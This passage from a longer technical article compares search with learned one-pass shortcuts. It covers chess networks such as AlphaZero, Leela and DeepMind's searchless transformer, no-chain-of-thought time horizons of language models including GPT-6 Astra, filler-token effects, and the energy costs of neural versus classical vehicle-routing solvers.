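| AlphaZero, value network | none beyond the next move | 1992 | 82.0% |
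| Leela, policy network | none | 2292 | 88.6% |
| DeepMind's 270-million-parameter network | none beyond the next move | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, value network | none beyond the next move | 2418 | 95.9% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Stockfish 16 (the teacher) | 0.05 seconds per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Leela | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16 | 1.5 seconds per position | 2935 | 100.0% |

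Search added a lot even to networks that play well without it. With 400 simulations, Leela was 566 Elo points stronger than its policy network alone and 440 points stronger than its value network alone. AlphaZero gained 693 points over its policy network. A player with a 566-point lead is expected to score 96% in a match.

A position has about 30 legal moves, so the two Stockfish versions in the table each get about 1.5 seconds per position. The version that divides this time equally among the moves is 224 points weaker than the one that can spend it on the moves that matter.

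Ruoss and colleagues warn that comparisons across the whole table are rough, because some players see the full game history and others only the current board, and because their training differed.

### Why one network has several ratings

The 270-million-parameter network also played fast games on Lichess, reaching a rating of 2895 against people and 2299 against other bots. The team used the bot rating to set the scale for their tournament ratings. Elo ratings only compare players within a pool, and people on Lichess rarely play bots, so the two scales can differ. The 596-point difference therefore doesn't show that the network plays that much worse against bots.

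Ruoss and colleagues suggest two other reasons for the gap. Bots don't resign hopeless positions as people tend to, so the network has to finish those games, which it does badly. A chess master who looked at its games also noticed occasional tactical mistakes, which bots may punish more severely than people do. The team did not test which explanation matters most.

*CHSM8* (2026), a paper about a transformer that plays in a style described in words, uses a third scale. It rates players against Stockfish and puts the same 270-million-parameter network at 2505. It rates the 136-million-parameter version higher, at 2584, although that version was 40 points weaker in the 2024 tournament.

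Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks. They point out that online ratings run well above ratings from games played in person, and that nobody has tested these networks at the slow time limits of serious tournaments. The only result they found outside online play was a five-game exhibition. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that one of Leela's policy networks won it 5–0 against a player rated above 2100. If we ignore draws, a player rated 2300 would win all five games against a 2100-rated opponent about a quarter of the time, so the result doesn't show whether the network plays at master or grandmaster level.

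### What "without search" leaves in

DeepMind's network estimates the value of one move at a time, so to choose a move it scores every legal one, which takes about 30 evaluations, and picks the highest. A value network such as Leela's does much the same by scoring each position that could come next. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2025) classes both methods as search of depth one. "Searchless" therefore means that nothing explicitly examines the opponent's replies.

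A policy network comes closer to a true shortcut because it gives probabilities for all moves in one pass. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) rated both kinds of player on a scale that fixes DeepMind's largest network at 2299. Their network, Leela-CF, has 191 million parameters and a design that fits the geometry of the board.

| Player | Rating | Puzzles solved | Arithmetic operations per move |
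|---|---|---|---|
| Leela-CF, one pass | 2374 | 93.5% | 7.6 billion |
| Leela-CF, scoring every legal move | 2466 | 97.2% | 152 billion |
| DeepMind, 9 million parameters | 2044 | 86.2% | 14.2 billion |
| DeepMind, 270 million parameters | 2299 | 94.2% | 427 billion |

Scoring every move added 92 points to Leela-CF but took 20 times the computation, assuming 20 legal moves per position, which Monroe and colleagues call a conservative figure. DeepMind's largest network does 56 times as much arithmetic per move as a single pass of Leela-CF. With that much computation, Leela-CF could run a small tree search. Ruoss and colleagues were not trying to build an efficient engine, and they say their networks would do poorly in tournaments with limited computing power.

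The newer network, Leela-CF, reached 2466 with the shortcut of scoring each legal move, about level with the 2470 that AlphaZero reached with 400 simulations in the 2024 tournament. The two numbers come from different tournaments, so the comparison is approximate.

### One network at five search budgets

The cleanest measurement of what search adds comes from Braun, who trained a small network by self-play and tested it with different numbers of simulations. The network has 6.32 million parameters, and training took 2.5 days on eight consumer graphics processors, which would cost $43.20 to rent for that time. Each match was 100 games against Stockfish 13, which was limited to a fixed number of positions per move.

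| Searches per move | Rating | Gain over the row above | Simulations in progress at once | Positions per move allowed to Stockfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1658 | – | – | 1,000 |
| 100 | 2456 | 798 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 2925 | 469 | 1 | 50,000 |
| 10,000 | 3114 | 189 | 4 | 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 3251 | 137 | 16 | 200,000 |

Search added 1,593 points in total to a network whose weights did not change. Half of that gain came from the first 100 simulations. Each doubling added about 141 points on average between 100 and 1,000 simulations, then 57 and 41 points over the next two increases in budget. Braun estimates that even the largest budget takes under five seconds a move.

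Braun tested each budget against two opponents and used the one that gave the more even match. Using the other opponents gives ratings of 1717, 2328, 2823, 3068 and 3247, or gains of 611, 495, 245 and 179. The first gain is much smaller, but the total is still 1,530. The individual gains are therefore uncertain by 50 to 200 points, but the overall size of the gain is not in doubt. Draws may also explain part of the decline in gains, because they pull match scores towards 50%. The network drew 24 of the 100 games in the first row's match and 56 in the last row's.

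The larger searches also start several simulations before earlier ones have finished. This keeps the graphics processor busy, but each simulation picks its path with less information. Braun found that at 1,000 searches, running 16 simulations at once lowered the rating by about 45 points and made the match more than ten times as fast. At 100 searches, it lowered the rating by about 235 points. The 3251 figure therefore probably slightly understates what 100,000 strictly sequential searches would achieve.

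In one test, 100 times more search did not make up for a much weaker network. Braun trained a "student" network on the same kind of data as the full network, but with 13.4 times fewer parameters. With 100,000 searches the student's rating was 2873, below the full network's 2925 with 1,000. By parameter count, the student did roughly seven times as much network arithmetic to reach that lower rating. Small networks also save less time than their size suggests. An earlier student, 13.2 times smaller than its teacher, could run only 186 searches in the time the teacher needed for 64. It lost that equal-time match by 166 points and needed 850 searches to draw level.

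*CHSM8* gives a similar example with ChessLFM, a language-model-style network with 231 million parameters. Its search raises its rating from 1687 to 2001 but increases its time per move from 24 milliseconds to 759. Two of the paper's own networks still rate 50 to 70 points higher with a single pass.

Researchers have looked for a fixed rate at which training can replace search. In 2021 Andy Jones measured one on small boards of Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. He found that a tenfold increase in training computation could replace about a 15-fold increase in search computation. That result is now mostly of historical interest, since it came from small networks in a simpler game, and Braun's students show how much the rate depends on the hardware and the number of searches.

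### Training search into the weights

Search can also improve the shortcut itself. In the method AlphaZero introduced, a program plays against itself using search and records how often it visited each move. Training then adjusts the policy network to predict each move's share of the visits and the value network to predict who won. In the example above, the policy network gave A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. After five simulations, their shares of the visits were 40%, 60% and 0%, which would be the policy network's new targets. (Real programs use hundreds of simulations for each target.) Each new search starts from the improved network and finds further corrections.

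Braun's training run went through about 100 billion simulations in this way, which is amortisation in its plainest form.

A network can learn from games that another network played using search. Monroe and colleagues trained Leela-CF on a fixed set of games from a 2024 Leela run, in which a 100-million-parameter network searched 600 positions for each move. In early experiments, the type of network that played the games hardly mattered, which suggests that the strength of the teacher (the network plus its search) matters far more than the type of network it uses.

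A better network then makes the next search stronger. Monroe and colleagues put Leela-CF and an older network of similar size into the full Leela engine and played 2,000 games at each of three time limits. Leela-CF won by 105 to 112 points. Without search, it led by 278 points in one-pass play and by 298 when every legal move was scored, so search removed more than half of the gap. Braun saw the opposite with one of his student networks, which trailed its teacher by 176 points when both used 25 searches and by 258 when both used 250. That student was much smaller than its teacher, and he suggests that deeper search amplified the teacher's better first guesses.

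### What did not transfer

DeepMind's network is 412 rating points weaker than the version of Stockfish that labelled its training data. The team could not say whether a larger network would close the gap. The network also fails about 23 times as many puzzles as Stockfish, though their accuracy scores of 95.4% and 99.8% look close.

Some of the failures come from the network's input and training data. Its input is only the current position, so it can't detect that a position is about to occur for the third time, which is a draw. The team added a rule that checks for this one move ahead. The network also has trouble finishing won games. Every forced win counts as 100% in its training data, so it doesn't distinguish a checkmate in three moves from one in five, and it may switch between plans until it no longer has a win. In play against people and bots, the team therefore used Stockfish when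 the network's top five moves all scored above 99%. If Stockfish also evaluated the position as won, it chose among the five. The system was therefore not entirely "searchless" in these games, although it used Stockfish only in positions the network was already winning.

To save computing power, an early version of Braun's system searched less near the end of long games and left those positions out of the main training data. The network then often failed to turn an advantage into a win, and in the worst period 27–32% of games reached the length limit. The unreliable scores of those unfinished games went back into training and made the problem worse. The network recovered after Braun restored the searched endgames, but he changed several other things at the same time.

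Miłosz and colleagues give two more general reasons why imitating a search prepares a network poorly for playing without one. Visit counts show which moves are worth examining, but a network without search has to choose a single move to play. It also makes weaker moves than the search it learned from, so it reaches kinds of positions that were rare in its training games.

To fix this, they let the policy network of a released Leela model play against itself without search and trained it on the results, with a penalty for dropping moves that the original network had considered promising. After about 2,000 training steps, accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and on four-move checkmates from 77% to 81%. Playing strength stayed level or rose slightly. In a comparison run, training the network only on puzzles produced the largest puzzle gains in the study but lowered its rating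 by about 260 points. So the puzzle scores that many papers report are weak evidence about playing strength.

### Do these networks look ahead internally?

A network that plays well in one pass might rely on patterns alone, or it might have learned to look a few moves ahead within its layers. Ruoss and colleagues compared small networks with equal numbers of parameters and found that those with 2 and 4 layers solved 55% and 41% of test puzzles, respectively, while those with 8, 16 or 32 layers solved about 80%. This fits the idea that look-ahead needs serial steps, but the evidence is indirect because deeper networks can be better for other reasons.

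In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined how Leela's policy network processes tactical puzzles that have one best line and are hard to judge without considering later moves. Altering the network's internal data on the squares where future moves would land had an unusually large effect on its output. They also found attention heads that pass information between the squares of later and earlier moves. A simple probe, a small model trained to read the network's internal data, predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

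The 92% figure applies only to positions in which Leela finds a single best line. Cruz (2025) found in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that Leela's look-ahead varies greatly with the position. In some positions the network processes information about the board up to seven moves ahead, and it seems to consider more than one line of play.

A network can find the winning move through internal look-ahead and still not play it. Miłosz and colleagues describe work on Leela's networks in which the middle layers often ranked the winning move first, but the final layers replaced it with a safer one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the tests by Jenner and colleagues on such "forgotten" puzzles and concluded that learned preferences override the look-ahead. The results of Miłosz and colleagues fit this. In 71% of the puzzles the original network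 failed, the right move was its second choice. Their training recovered only near misses of this kind, and no solutions to which the original network gave a probability below about 5%.

Ye and colleagues tried to train a network, DiffuSearch, to look ahead. It is a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into data through repeated refinement. It starts with the current position followed by noise, and over 20 steps it turns the noise into the next move, the resulting position, the reply, and so on for four moves. The team trained it on lines of play from Stockfish and compared it with other networks of the same basic design.

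| Player | Rating after training on 10,000 games | Rating after 100,000 games |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network, one pass | 1075 | 1467 |
| Network scoring every legal move | 1294 | 1521 |
| Policy and value networks with 100 simulations | 1186 | 1469 |
| DiffuSearch | 1728 | 1995 |

DiffuSearch beat tree search by more than 500 points with both datasets, but the tree search was a weak opponent. Its 100 simulations added 111 points with the smaller dataset and 2 with the larger one, while Leela gained 566 from 400 simulations. The value network that guided the search was poor. With 100,000 training games, it was almost 400 points weaker than the policy network when each played alone. The result shows that predicting the future helps small networks with little training data, but not that this can replace search guided by a good network.

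It is also uncertain whether DiffuSearch compares lines of play the way a search does. When trained without predicting future play, the network chose the same move as Stockfish 22.1% of the time. Training it to predict random moves and the correct resulting positions raised that to 39.5%, and training it to predict Stockfish's moves instead raised it to 41.3%. About nine-tenths of the gain therefore came from learning how moves change the board. DiffuSearch's predictions also quickly get worse further ahead. In the version trained on 10,000 games, the fourth move it predicted was legal only half the time.

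### Engine ratings in 2026

The strongest chess programs still search. As of 19 April 2026, the Computer Chess Rating Lists, a volunteer project that plays engines against each other, rated Stockfish at 3652 and Leela at 3444 for games at 40 moves in 15 minutes (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*). That difference predicts that Stockfish would score 77% of the points against Leela. Leela can still win events. Monroe and colleagues report that versions of Leela using other networks with the same design as Leela-CF finished ahead of Stockfish in a knockout cup and two other online tournaments.

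Stockfish 19 appeared in September 2026, and its developers measured a gain of up to 44 points over version 18. Adding this gain to 3652 would be a mistake because the developers' tests use different opponents and conditions. Ratings also differ between lists from the same project. Banks (2026), *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, lists Stockfish 18 at 4093 in Fischer Random chess, which shuffles the starting position, and at 3829 in another variant, Chess324.

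The two leading engines, Stockfish and Leela, both combine a network with search. Stockfish uses a small, specialised network that evaluates positions very quickly, so it can search far more of them than Leela, which uses a much larger network.

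## How much can a language model work out without writing its reasoning?

A chess network's strength without search can be measured by having it play rated games with its search switched off. No equivalent rating covers the mix of arithmetic, code, puzzles and general knowledge that people use language models for, so researchers grade questions by how long they take a person. A model's no-reasoning time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it gets right half the time when it has to answer immediately.

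### How researchers measure it

In June 2026, Ward, Gould and Woodruff measured this horizon for 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. "CoT" is short for chain of thought. Their 43 benchmarks cover mathematics, coding, knowledge, software tool use and several safety-related skills.

Recent models often write out their reasoning even when a question doesn't need it, so the team used prompts and output formats that left no room for it. Long replies can also contain reasoning, for example in code comments, so the main figures come from about 30 benchmarks with very short answers.

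Next, the team needed to know how long each question would take a person with a calculator, pencil and paper. Some benchmarks came with such data, and the team ran small trials for others. For the rest, it gave Claude Opus 4.7, a language model made by Anthropic, examples with known human times and used the model's estimates. Part of the scale therefore relies on a language model's guesses, but the trend over the years is roughly the same with only the measured times.

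The scores also have to allow for luck. On questions with four choices, a model that guesses gets 25% right, so a raw score of 62.5% counts as 50%, halfway between guessing and perfection. The team then fits a logistic curve, which falls from 1 towards 0 as questions take people longer:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^s)

Here t is the time a human takes to answer a question, and s sets how steeply the curve falls. T is the time horizon, the value of t at which the success rate is one half.

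Human time is an odd way to measure a machine's work, so Ward and colleagues also measured the questions in reasoning tokens. They gave each question eight times to o3-mini, an older OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning, and recorded the fewest reasoning tokens that led to a right answer. They dropped questions that o3-mini never solved, which loses little because a model that answers immediately rarely solves those.

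### Results up to GPT-5.5

GPT-5.5 had the longest horizon in the June study, at about 3 minutes of human time or about 1,500 of o3-mini's tokens. The 95% confidence interval for the human-time figure runs from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. The interval comes from repeating the calculation 10,000 times with randomly resampled benchmarks, questions and answers. An interval that wide means the horizon depends heavily on which benchmarks are in the suite.

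Since 2019 the horizon has doubled every 373 days on average, with an interval of 167 to 691 days. Measured in tokens, it has doubled every 437 days, with a narrower interval of 341 to 571 days that excludes uncertainty in the token counts. If the trend continued, models would reach a horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

Horizons with written reasoning have grown about twice as fast. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that they doubled every 182 days on software tasks where models could reason as they worked. Horizons with and without written reasoning grew at a similar pace until GPT-4, in 2023. Ward and colleagues conclude that most of the progress since then has come from written reasoning rather than from what a model can do in one pass.

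### GPT-6 Astra and a test that was too easy

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September 2026, and within days members of the same team ran it on 37 of their benchmarks. Users can't switch Astra's reasoning off completely, so the team chose the low-effort setting and told the model to give its final answer as the first token. OpenAI's system reported no hidden reasoning tokens. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's 50% time horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes.

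That estimate is rough because much of the suite was too easy. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the benchmarks, compared with four for GPT-5.5. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, researchers need many questions that it fails, but few questions in the suite take people longer than half an hour. The fitted curve was nearly flat, so tiny changes in the data moved the 50% point by hours. The best fit put the horizon at 2.5 hours, while resampling gave a median of 7.2 hours and an interval that started at 13 minutes and had no meaningful upper end.

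The team responded by adding ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assuming Astra would score zero on all of them. This lowered the best fit to 18.7 minutes, with an interval of 8 minutes to 1 hour. The table gives the median horizon for other numbers of imaginary benchmarks and other lengths of the shortest one.

| Shortest imaginary benchmark | 1 added | 3 added | 10 added | 20 added |
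|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.1 hours | 37 min | 18 min | 13 min |
| 4 hours | 1.2 hours | 43 min | 24 min | 19 min |
| 32 hours | 1.6 hours | 60 min | 36 min | 28 min |

The team thinks zero is a fair assumption because Astra does badly on some puzzles that take people only minutes, and because a horizon of 32 hours seems implausible. A commenter on *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* wasn't persuaded. He wrote that, given the data, a 60% success rate on tasks of two to four hours wouldn't surprise him. He would say only that Astra has no well-defined horizon and that, if it had one, it would be above 8 minutes.

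The commenter is right that the upper end of the estimate comes from the assumption. The lower end is more stable, staying between 6 and 11 minutes however many imaginary benchmarks the team adds. Removing every benchmark on which Astra's performance hardly varied gives 9.2 minutes, which is probably too low because it excludes the tasks Astra does best.

The team's competition mathematics problems alone, without any imaginary tasks, give a median horizon of 24 minutes, with an interval of 17 to 41. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute separately measured horizons on competition mathematics and found 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

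If 19 minutes is about right for the whole suite, the horizon doubled 2.6 times from GPT-5.5 to Astra, which would have taken 2.7 years at the earlier rate. The June study projected that horizons would not reach that length until nearly 2030.

### Half right is a low standard

Few people would give a task to a program that fails half the time. The fitted curve also gives the task length at which Astra reaches other success rates.

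| Success rate | Human time of the task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 21 seconds |
| 80% | 1.5 minutes |
| 50% | 19 minutes |
| 20% | 3.8 hours |

The 50% horizon is about 12 times as long as the 80% horizon. If one wrong answer in five is acceptable, Astra's immediate answers are suitable only for tasks that take a person a minute and a half or less.

The 80% horizon is also better supported than the more famous 50% horizon. Adding the imaginary benchmarks cut the 50% horizon from 150 minutes to 19, but only moved the 80% horizon from 60 seconds to about 90. The suite has many questions that take around a minute, so that part of the curve is based on real answers. The interval for the 80% horizon is 29 seconds to 4.5 minutes.

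The curve falls this slowly because the time a problem takes a person is a poor predictor of how hard it is for a model. Astra fails some puzzles that take a person half a minute and solves some problems that take half an hour.

### What improved and what did not

The table gives the percentage of correct answers without reasoning. The last column gives Astra's 50% horizon on each benchmark alone, where the team could estimate one.

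| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Astra's horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of links | 63 | 100 | – |
| Predicting the results of code tests | 54 | 98 | – |
| ARC-AGI-1 (finding the rule behind coloured grids) | 28 | 92 | – |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64 | 89 | – |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 | 1.2 min |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 | 24 min |
| Tower of London (planning a series of moves) | 37 | 70 | 17 s |
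| ARC-AGI-2 (harder grids) | 1 | 55 | 5.7 min |
| Logic puzzles | 3 | 35 | 1.6 min |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 | 1.5 min |
| Crosswords | 14 | 24 | 28 s |
| KenKen (number grids with arithmetic clues) | 3 | 15 | 15 s |

The two columns of scores are not perfectly comparable because the team sampled eight answers per question from GPT-5.5 and one from Astra, and used a different prompt for Astra that was better at getting immediate answers. These differences could account for a few points but hardly for a rise from 1% to 55%.

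Astra's horizon is about 100 times as long in competition mathematics as in KenKen, likely in part because the problems are structured differently. Astra followed chains of up to ten links without an error. A chain that long needs only about four rounds of the doubling method that the locker assistants used, which fits easily into the layers of one pass. Sudoku is less suited to a single pass because each cell limits the others. People eliminate options, sometimes guess, and go back when a guess leads to a contradiction, but a single pass has to produce an answer without trying one out first. Sudoku on grids of any size also belongs to a family of problems, called NP-complete, for which nobody knows a fast general method.

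Structure can't be the whole explanation, because chess puzzles and the Tower of London also require looking ahead, and Astra's scores on them roughly doubled. Training probably matters too. There are many annotated chess games online, and a winning combination often resembles earlier ones, whereas a solved Sudoku grid helps little with the next. The September run did not separate the two explanations. Separating them would require puzzles with the same structure but different amounts of exposure in training.

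Without written reasoning, model scores on school mathematics have risen close to the maximum. On GSM1k, a newer set of problems in the style of GSM8K, GPT-5.5 scored 84% and Astra 97%. Kurtulush's largest model, from 2024, scored lower than Astra on the original GSM8K problems even when it could write out its reasoning. The frontier models are presumably far larger than Kurtulush's, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. Still, one model can use a shortcut on a task that another has to solve step by step.

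### Is it memory?

Models may have memorised some of the right answers in training. Ward and colleagues accept that some of their questions test factual recall, though they think their main result mostly reflects reasoning. Competition problems are a particular worry because old ones circulate online with solutions. The UK institute warned that leaked problems may have inflated its 30.9-minute figure.

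Rohan Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without …*, suspected that Astra's results came from memorising leaked data. He wrote 24 new prompts to test this, most of them chains of facts, and ran each at least 20 times on Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. One question starts from Belgrade and requires the model to recall which inventor the city's airport is named after, count the letters in the surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Subramani then made the starting point harder to find.

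| How the question identifies Belgrade | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the last capital down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| As the last capital down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Astra can't have memorised these questions, because they didn't exist when it was trained. It must have combined separate facts, or enough of them to make a good guess. Subramani puts its limit at about four or five steps when one of the facts is fairly obscure, compared with two or three for Sol. Neither model ever decoded a short message in a cipher, even with a worked example in the prompt.

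The test has only 24 prompts, all chosen by one person. Running a question 50 times gives a precise score for that question but little information about others. The test is still better evidence against pure memorisation than any score on a public benchmark. It also shows that time horizons carry over poorly between tasks. Subramani thinks that a person who knew the facts could answer the questions Astra missed in under two minutes, far below its supposed horizon of 15 to 40 minutes.

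He suspects that the cause is a looped design. An ordinary network can look up a fact only in the layers that store it. If layer 10 works out that the river is the Danube, but layer 6 stores the facts about the Danube's capitals, the network has already passed the layer it needs. A loop runs the layers again, so the network can look up those facts on the next pass. It also carries the whole internal state back to the start, which is much more information than a single written word.

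The Information, a technology news site, reported before Astra's release that the model uses such a design. Subramani thinks that a loop might matter a great deal for looking up facts even if it at most doubles a network's depth. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in an article that Wallstreetcn carried in Chinese, argues that Astra's chains of thought are shorter because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and rechecks its work less, not because of loops or hidden reasoning. His argument explains shorter chains better than it explains correct answers with no chain at all. To settle the question, researchers would have to compare versions of the same model with and without the loop.

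### Why meaningless tokens help

The September team also tried padding the input. After each question it added the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on up to N, and told the model that they were filler. Astra still had to answer with its first token. On competition mathematics, where it scored 77.1% without filler, the gains were:

| Filler numbers added | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
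| Gain in percentage points | 2.1 | 6.5 | 9.5 | 12.4 | 11.6 |

The best result removed more than half of Astra's remaining errors. The interval for this gain is 10.0 to 14.6 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Gains elsewhere were smaller, reaching at most 3.7 points on the graduate science questions, and there was no room for improvement on link-following.

Filler numbers contain no information about the problem, but the network does a full set of calculations at every token. Each token can use information only from itself and earlier tokens, so when a prompt ends with the question, only the last few tokens have access to the whole problem, and most of the calculation has to happen there. Filler after the question adds hundreds of tokens with access to all of it. The network can work on a different part of the problem at each one and use the results at the final token.

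Suppose a problem asks for the whole number up to 100 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, 3 when divided by 5, and 2 when divided by 7. With 100 filler tokens, a model could in principle test one candidate at each token, and the last position would only have to find the one that passed, which is 23. Without filler, the model has to fit all the tests into a few positions or use a more efficient method. Nobody has shown that Astra uses its filler in such an orderly way.

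Tests on the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 are evidence against a rival explanation, that filler works by hinting that the question is hard or that an exact answer is expected. Counting to 300 raised its score on easier competition problems from 45% to 51%, as did meaningless Latin, and rows of dots raised it to 50%. Repeating the problem several times also worked, and changing how the prompt described the filler made almost no difference. Models from before 2024 gained nothing from filler unless researchers had trained them to use it.

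Filler, like the padding that Svete and colleagues studied, adds hardly any serial depth, so it should help least where each step depends on the one before. It also adds little time, because the model reads all 500 numbers in one parallel pass, whereas 500 tokens of written reasoning take 500 sequential passes. The extra computation still uses energy.

### The same models with reasoning

Astra scores much higher with written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, while the model without written reasoning misses almost a quarter of much easier competition problems. The announcement also reports 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, in which a player has to explore unfamiliar games and work out their rules. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on that benchmark. Because Astra improved a great deal both with and without written reasoning,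 its longer no-reasoning horizon isn't evidence that shortcuts are catching up with search.

These benchmarks differ from the ones in the no-reasoning suite, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The cleanest comparison would give one model the same questions with and without reasoning, as Kurtulush did with the 2024 models. For a frontier model, the closest evidence comes from measuring questions by how many reasoning tokens another model needed. On questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens of reasoning, GPT-5.5 was right about half the time without writing any. That is a substantial replacement for search, but o3-mini was an old model by then.

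### Does a model know the answer before it starts writing?

If a model can solve many problems in one pass, it might already have settled on an answer before it writes out its reasoning. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Tencent tested this in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*. They trained probes to predict what was still to come in a chain of thought, including the final answer, the next words and the remaining length, from the model's internal state at each point. If the model has a full plan, the probes should be able to predict these things near the beginning.

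On problems made of many small steps, the probes could predict the answer only near the end, once the model had done the steps that the answer depended on. Their predictions of upcoming words quickly got worse the further ahead those words were. The probes couldn't reliably predict how long the reasoning would be, and where they seemed to, the length could often be predicted from the task itself. Early in the chain they found a vague indication of the answer, but it was less accurate than the same model's answer when told to reply immediately.

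A likely explanation for that last result is that the same network uses its whole pass on the answer when it has to answer immediately, but uses each pass on the next small step when it is going to write more. Probes can miss information that the network stores in a form they can't read. The models in this study, which included Qwen3-32B, are also less capable than Astra.

The early indication is good enough to be useful on easy questions. Xu and colleagues used it to decide when a model could skip its written reasoning. The model skipped the reasoning on 16.2% of questions in CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and 12.4% in MMLU, a broader knowledge test, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.03.

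## Do trained solvers beat classical algorithms on routing and logic problems?

Trained solvers for routing and logic problems compete with classical algorithms that programmers have spent decades improving. By contrast, researchers usually measure a chess network or a language model against itself, with and without extra steps.

### Two ways to plan delivery routes

The vehicle routing problem extends the travelling salesman problem to a fleet. Vehicles with limited capacity start from a depot and deliver goods to a list of customers, and the task is to find the set of round trips with the smallest total length. The planner has to decide which customers each vehicle serves and in what order. If 50 customers each order between one and nine units and a vehicle holds 40, the orders total about 250 units and the plan needs about seven vehicles.

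Finding the best plan is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, such as Sudoku on grids of any size. The *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) gives this difficulty as the reason for decades of research into heuristics that find good routes in an acceptable time.

Hybrid genetic search is one of the strongest classical routing algorithms. It keeps a collection of complete plans and combines parts of two to make a new one. Local search then shortens the new plan by moving customers between vehicles, swapping them and reversing stretches of a route, as 2-opt does. The algorithm keeps the best plans and some unusual ones so that it doesn't settle on one kind of plan too early. It repeats this cycle and can stop after any number of iterations.

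Trained solvers either build a plan from scratch or improve an existing one. The attention model, a typical example of the first kind, takes every customer's location and order size as input, then chooses stops one at a time, excluding customers whose orders no longer fit in the vehicle. It needs no solved examples, because training makes the choices that led to shorter routes more likely.

A single plan built this way is a pure shortcut, but in practice users generate many. POMO builds one plan starting from each customer on each of eight rotated or mirrored versions of the map. With 50 customers, it produces 400 plans and returns the shortest.

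### When training pays for itself

A trained solver uses a lot of energy before it plans its first route. Afifi (2026), in *An Amortized Efficiency Threshold for Comparing Neural and Heuristic Solvers in Combinatorial Optimization*, calculates how many problems it must solve to recover that energy:

break-even number = training energy / (classical solver's energy per problem − trained solver's energy per problem)

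The formula applies only if both solvers meet the same quality standard. Under Afifi's main standard, routes must be less than 5% longer than the best known, both on average and on at least 95% of problems.

Afifi trained an attention model on four million random problems with 50 customers, which took 5.4 hours on a workstation and used 4.62 megajoules (about 1.3 kilowatt-hours). The model then used 6.60 joules to build 400 plans for each problem, while hybrid genetic search used 40.69 joules in a ten-second run. The model saved 34.09 joules per problem, so it would make up for its training energy after about 135,500 problems. A firm that solved 1,000 a day would reach that number in four and a half months.

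The 4.62 megajoules covers training one model but not the experiments that led to its design. If the firm trained a new model every 30,000 problems, training would use 154 joules per problem, far more than the 34 joules the model saves.

### Ten iterations instead of ten seconds

Afifi then tried shorter runs of the classical solver on 256 practice problems, picked the shortest run length that met the standard, and tested it on 512 other problems. Ten iterations were enough for problems with 50 customers.

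| Solver | Average excess length | Strictest standard it meets | Energy per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention model, 400 plans | 1.78% | 3.49% | 6.60 J |
| Hybrid genetic search, 10 seconds | about 0% | about 0% | 40.69 J |
| Hybrid genetic search, 10 iterations | 1.96% | 4.34% | 0.184 J |

The trained solver uses 36 times as much energy per problem as the ten-iteration run, so each further problem widens the gap and the solver never recovers the energy used to train it. The lowest-energy trained setting that met the 5% standard used 1.59 joules per problem, still more than eight times as much as the ten-iteration run.

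The ten-second run produces the best routes in the table, but it is a weak baseline because it uses 221 times the energy of the short run to remove a two percent excess that the standard permits. A firm with a ten-second service would save energy by switching to the trained solver, but only after 135,500 problems. It could save more by changing one setting in the program it already has, which would save about 40.5 joules per problem from the first problem on.

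The break-even number also depends on what the energy meter covers. On a second machine, it fell to about 23,200 problems, partly because the meter there also counted the energy used by a graphics processor that sat idle while the classical solver ran. The short classical run still beat every trained setting on that machine.

With a 10% tolerance instead of 5%, the trained solver beats the classical setting in one case. On problems with 100 customers, building a single plan meets the tolerance and uses 0.119 joules per problem, against 0.407 for the classical setting. Training used about 30 megajoules, so the trained solver saves energy overall only after roughly 103 million problems. At the 5% tolerance, single plans failed for both problem sizes.

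Afifi tested small networks, each with fewer than a million parameters, on randomly placed customers. Real customer locations are more predictable, which might favour trained solvers.

### Routing under equal time limits

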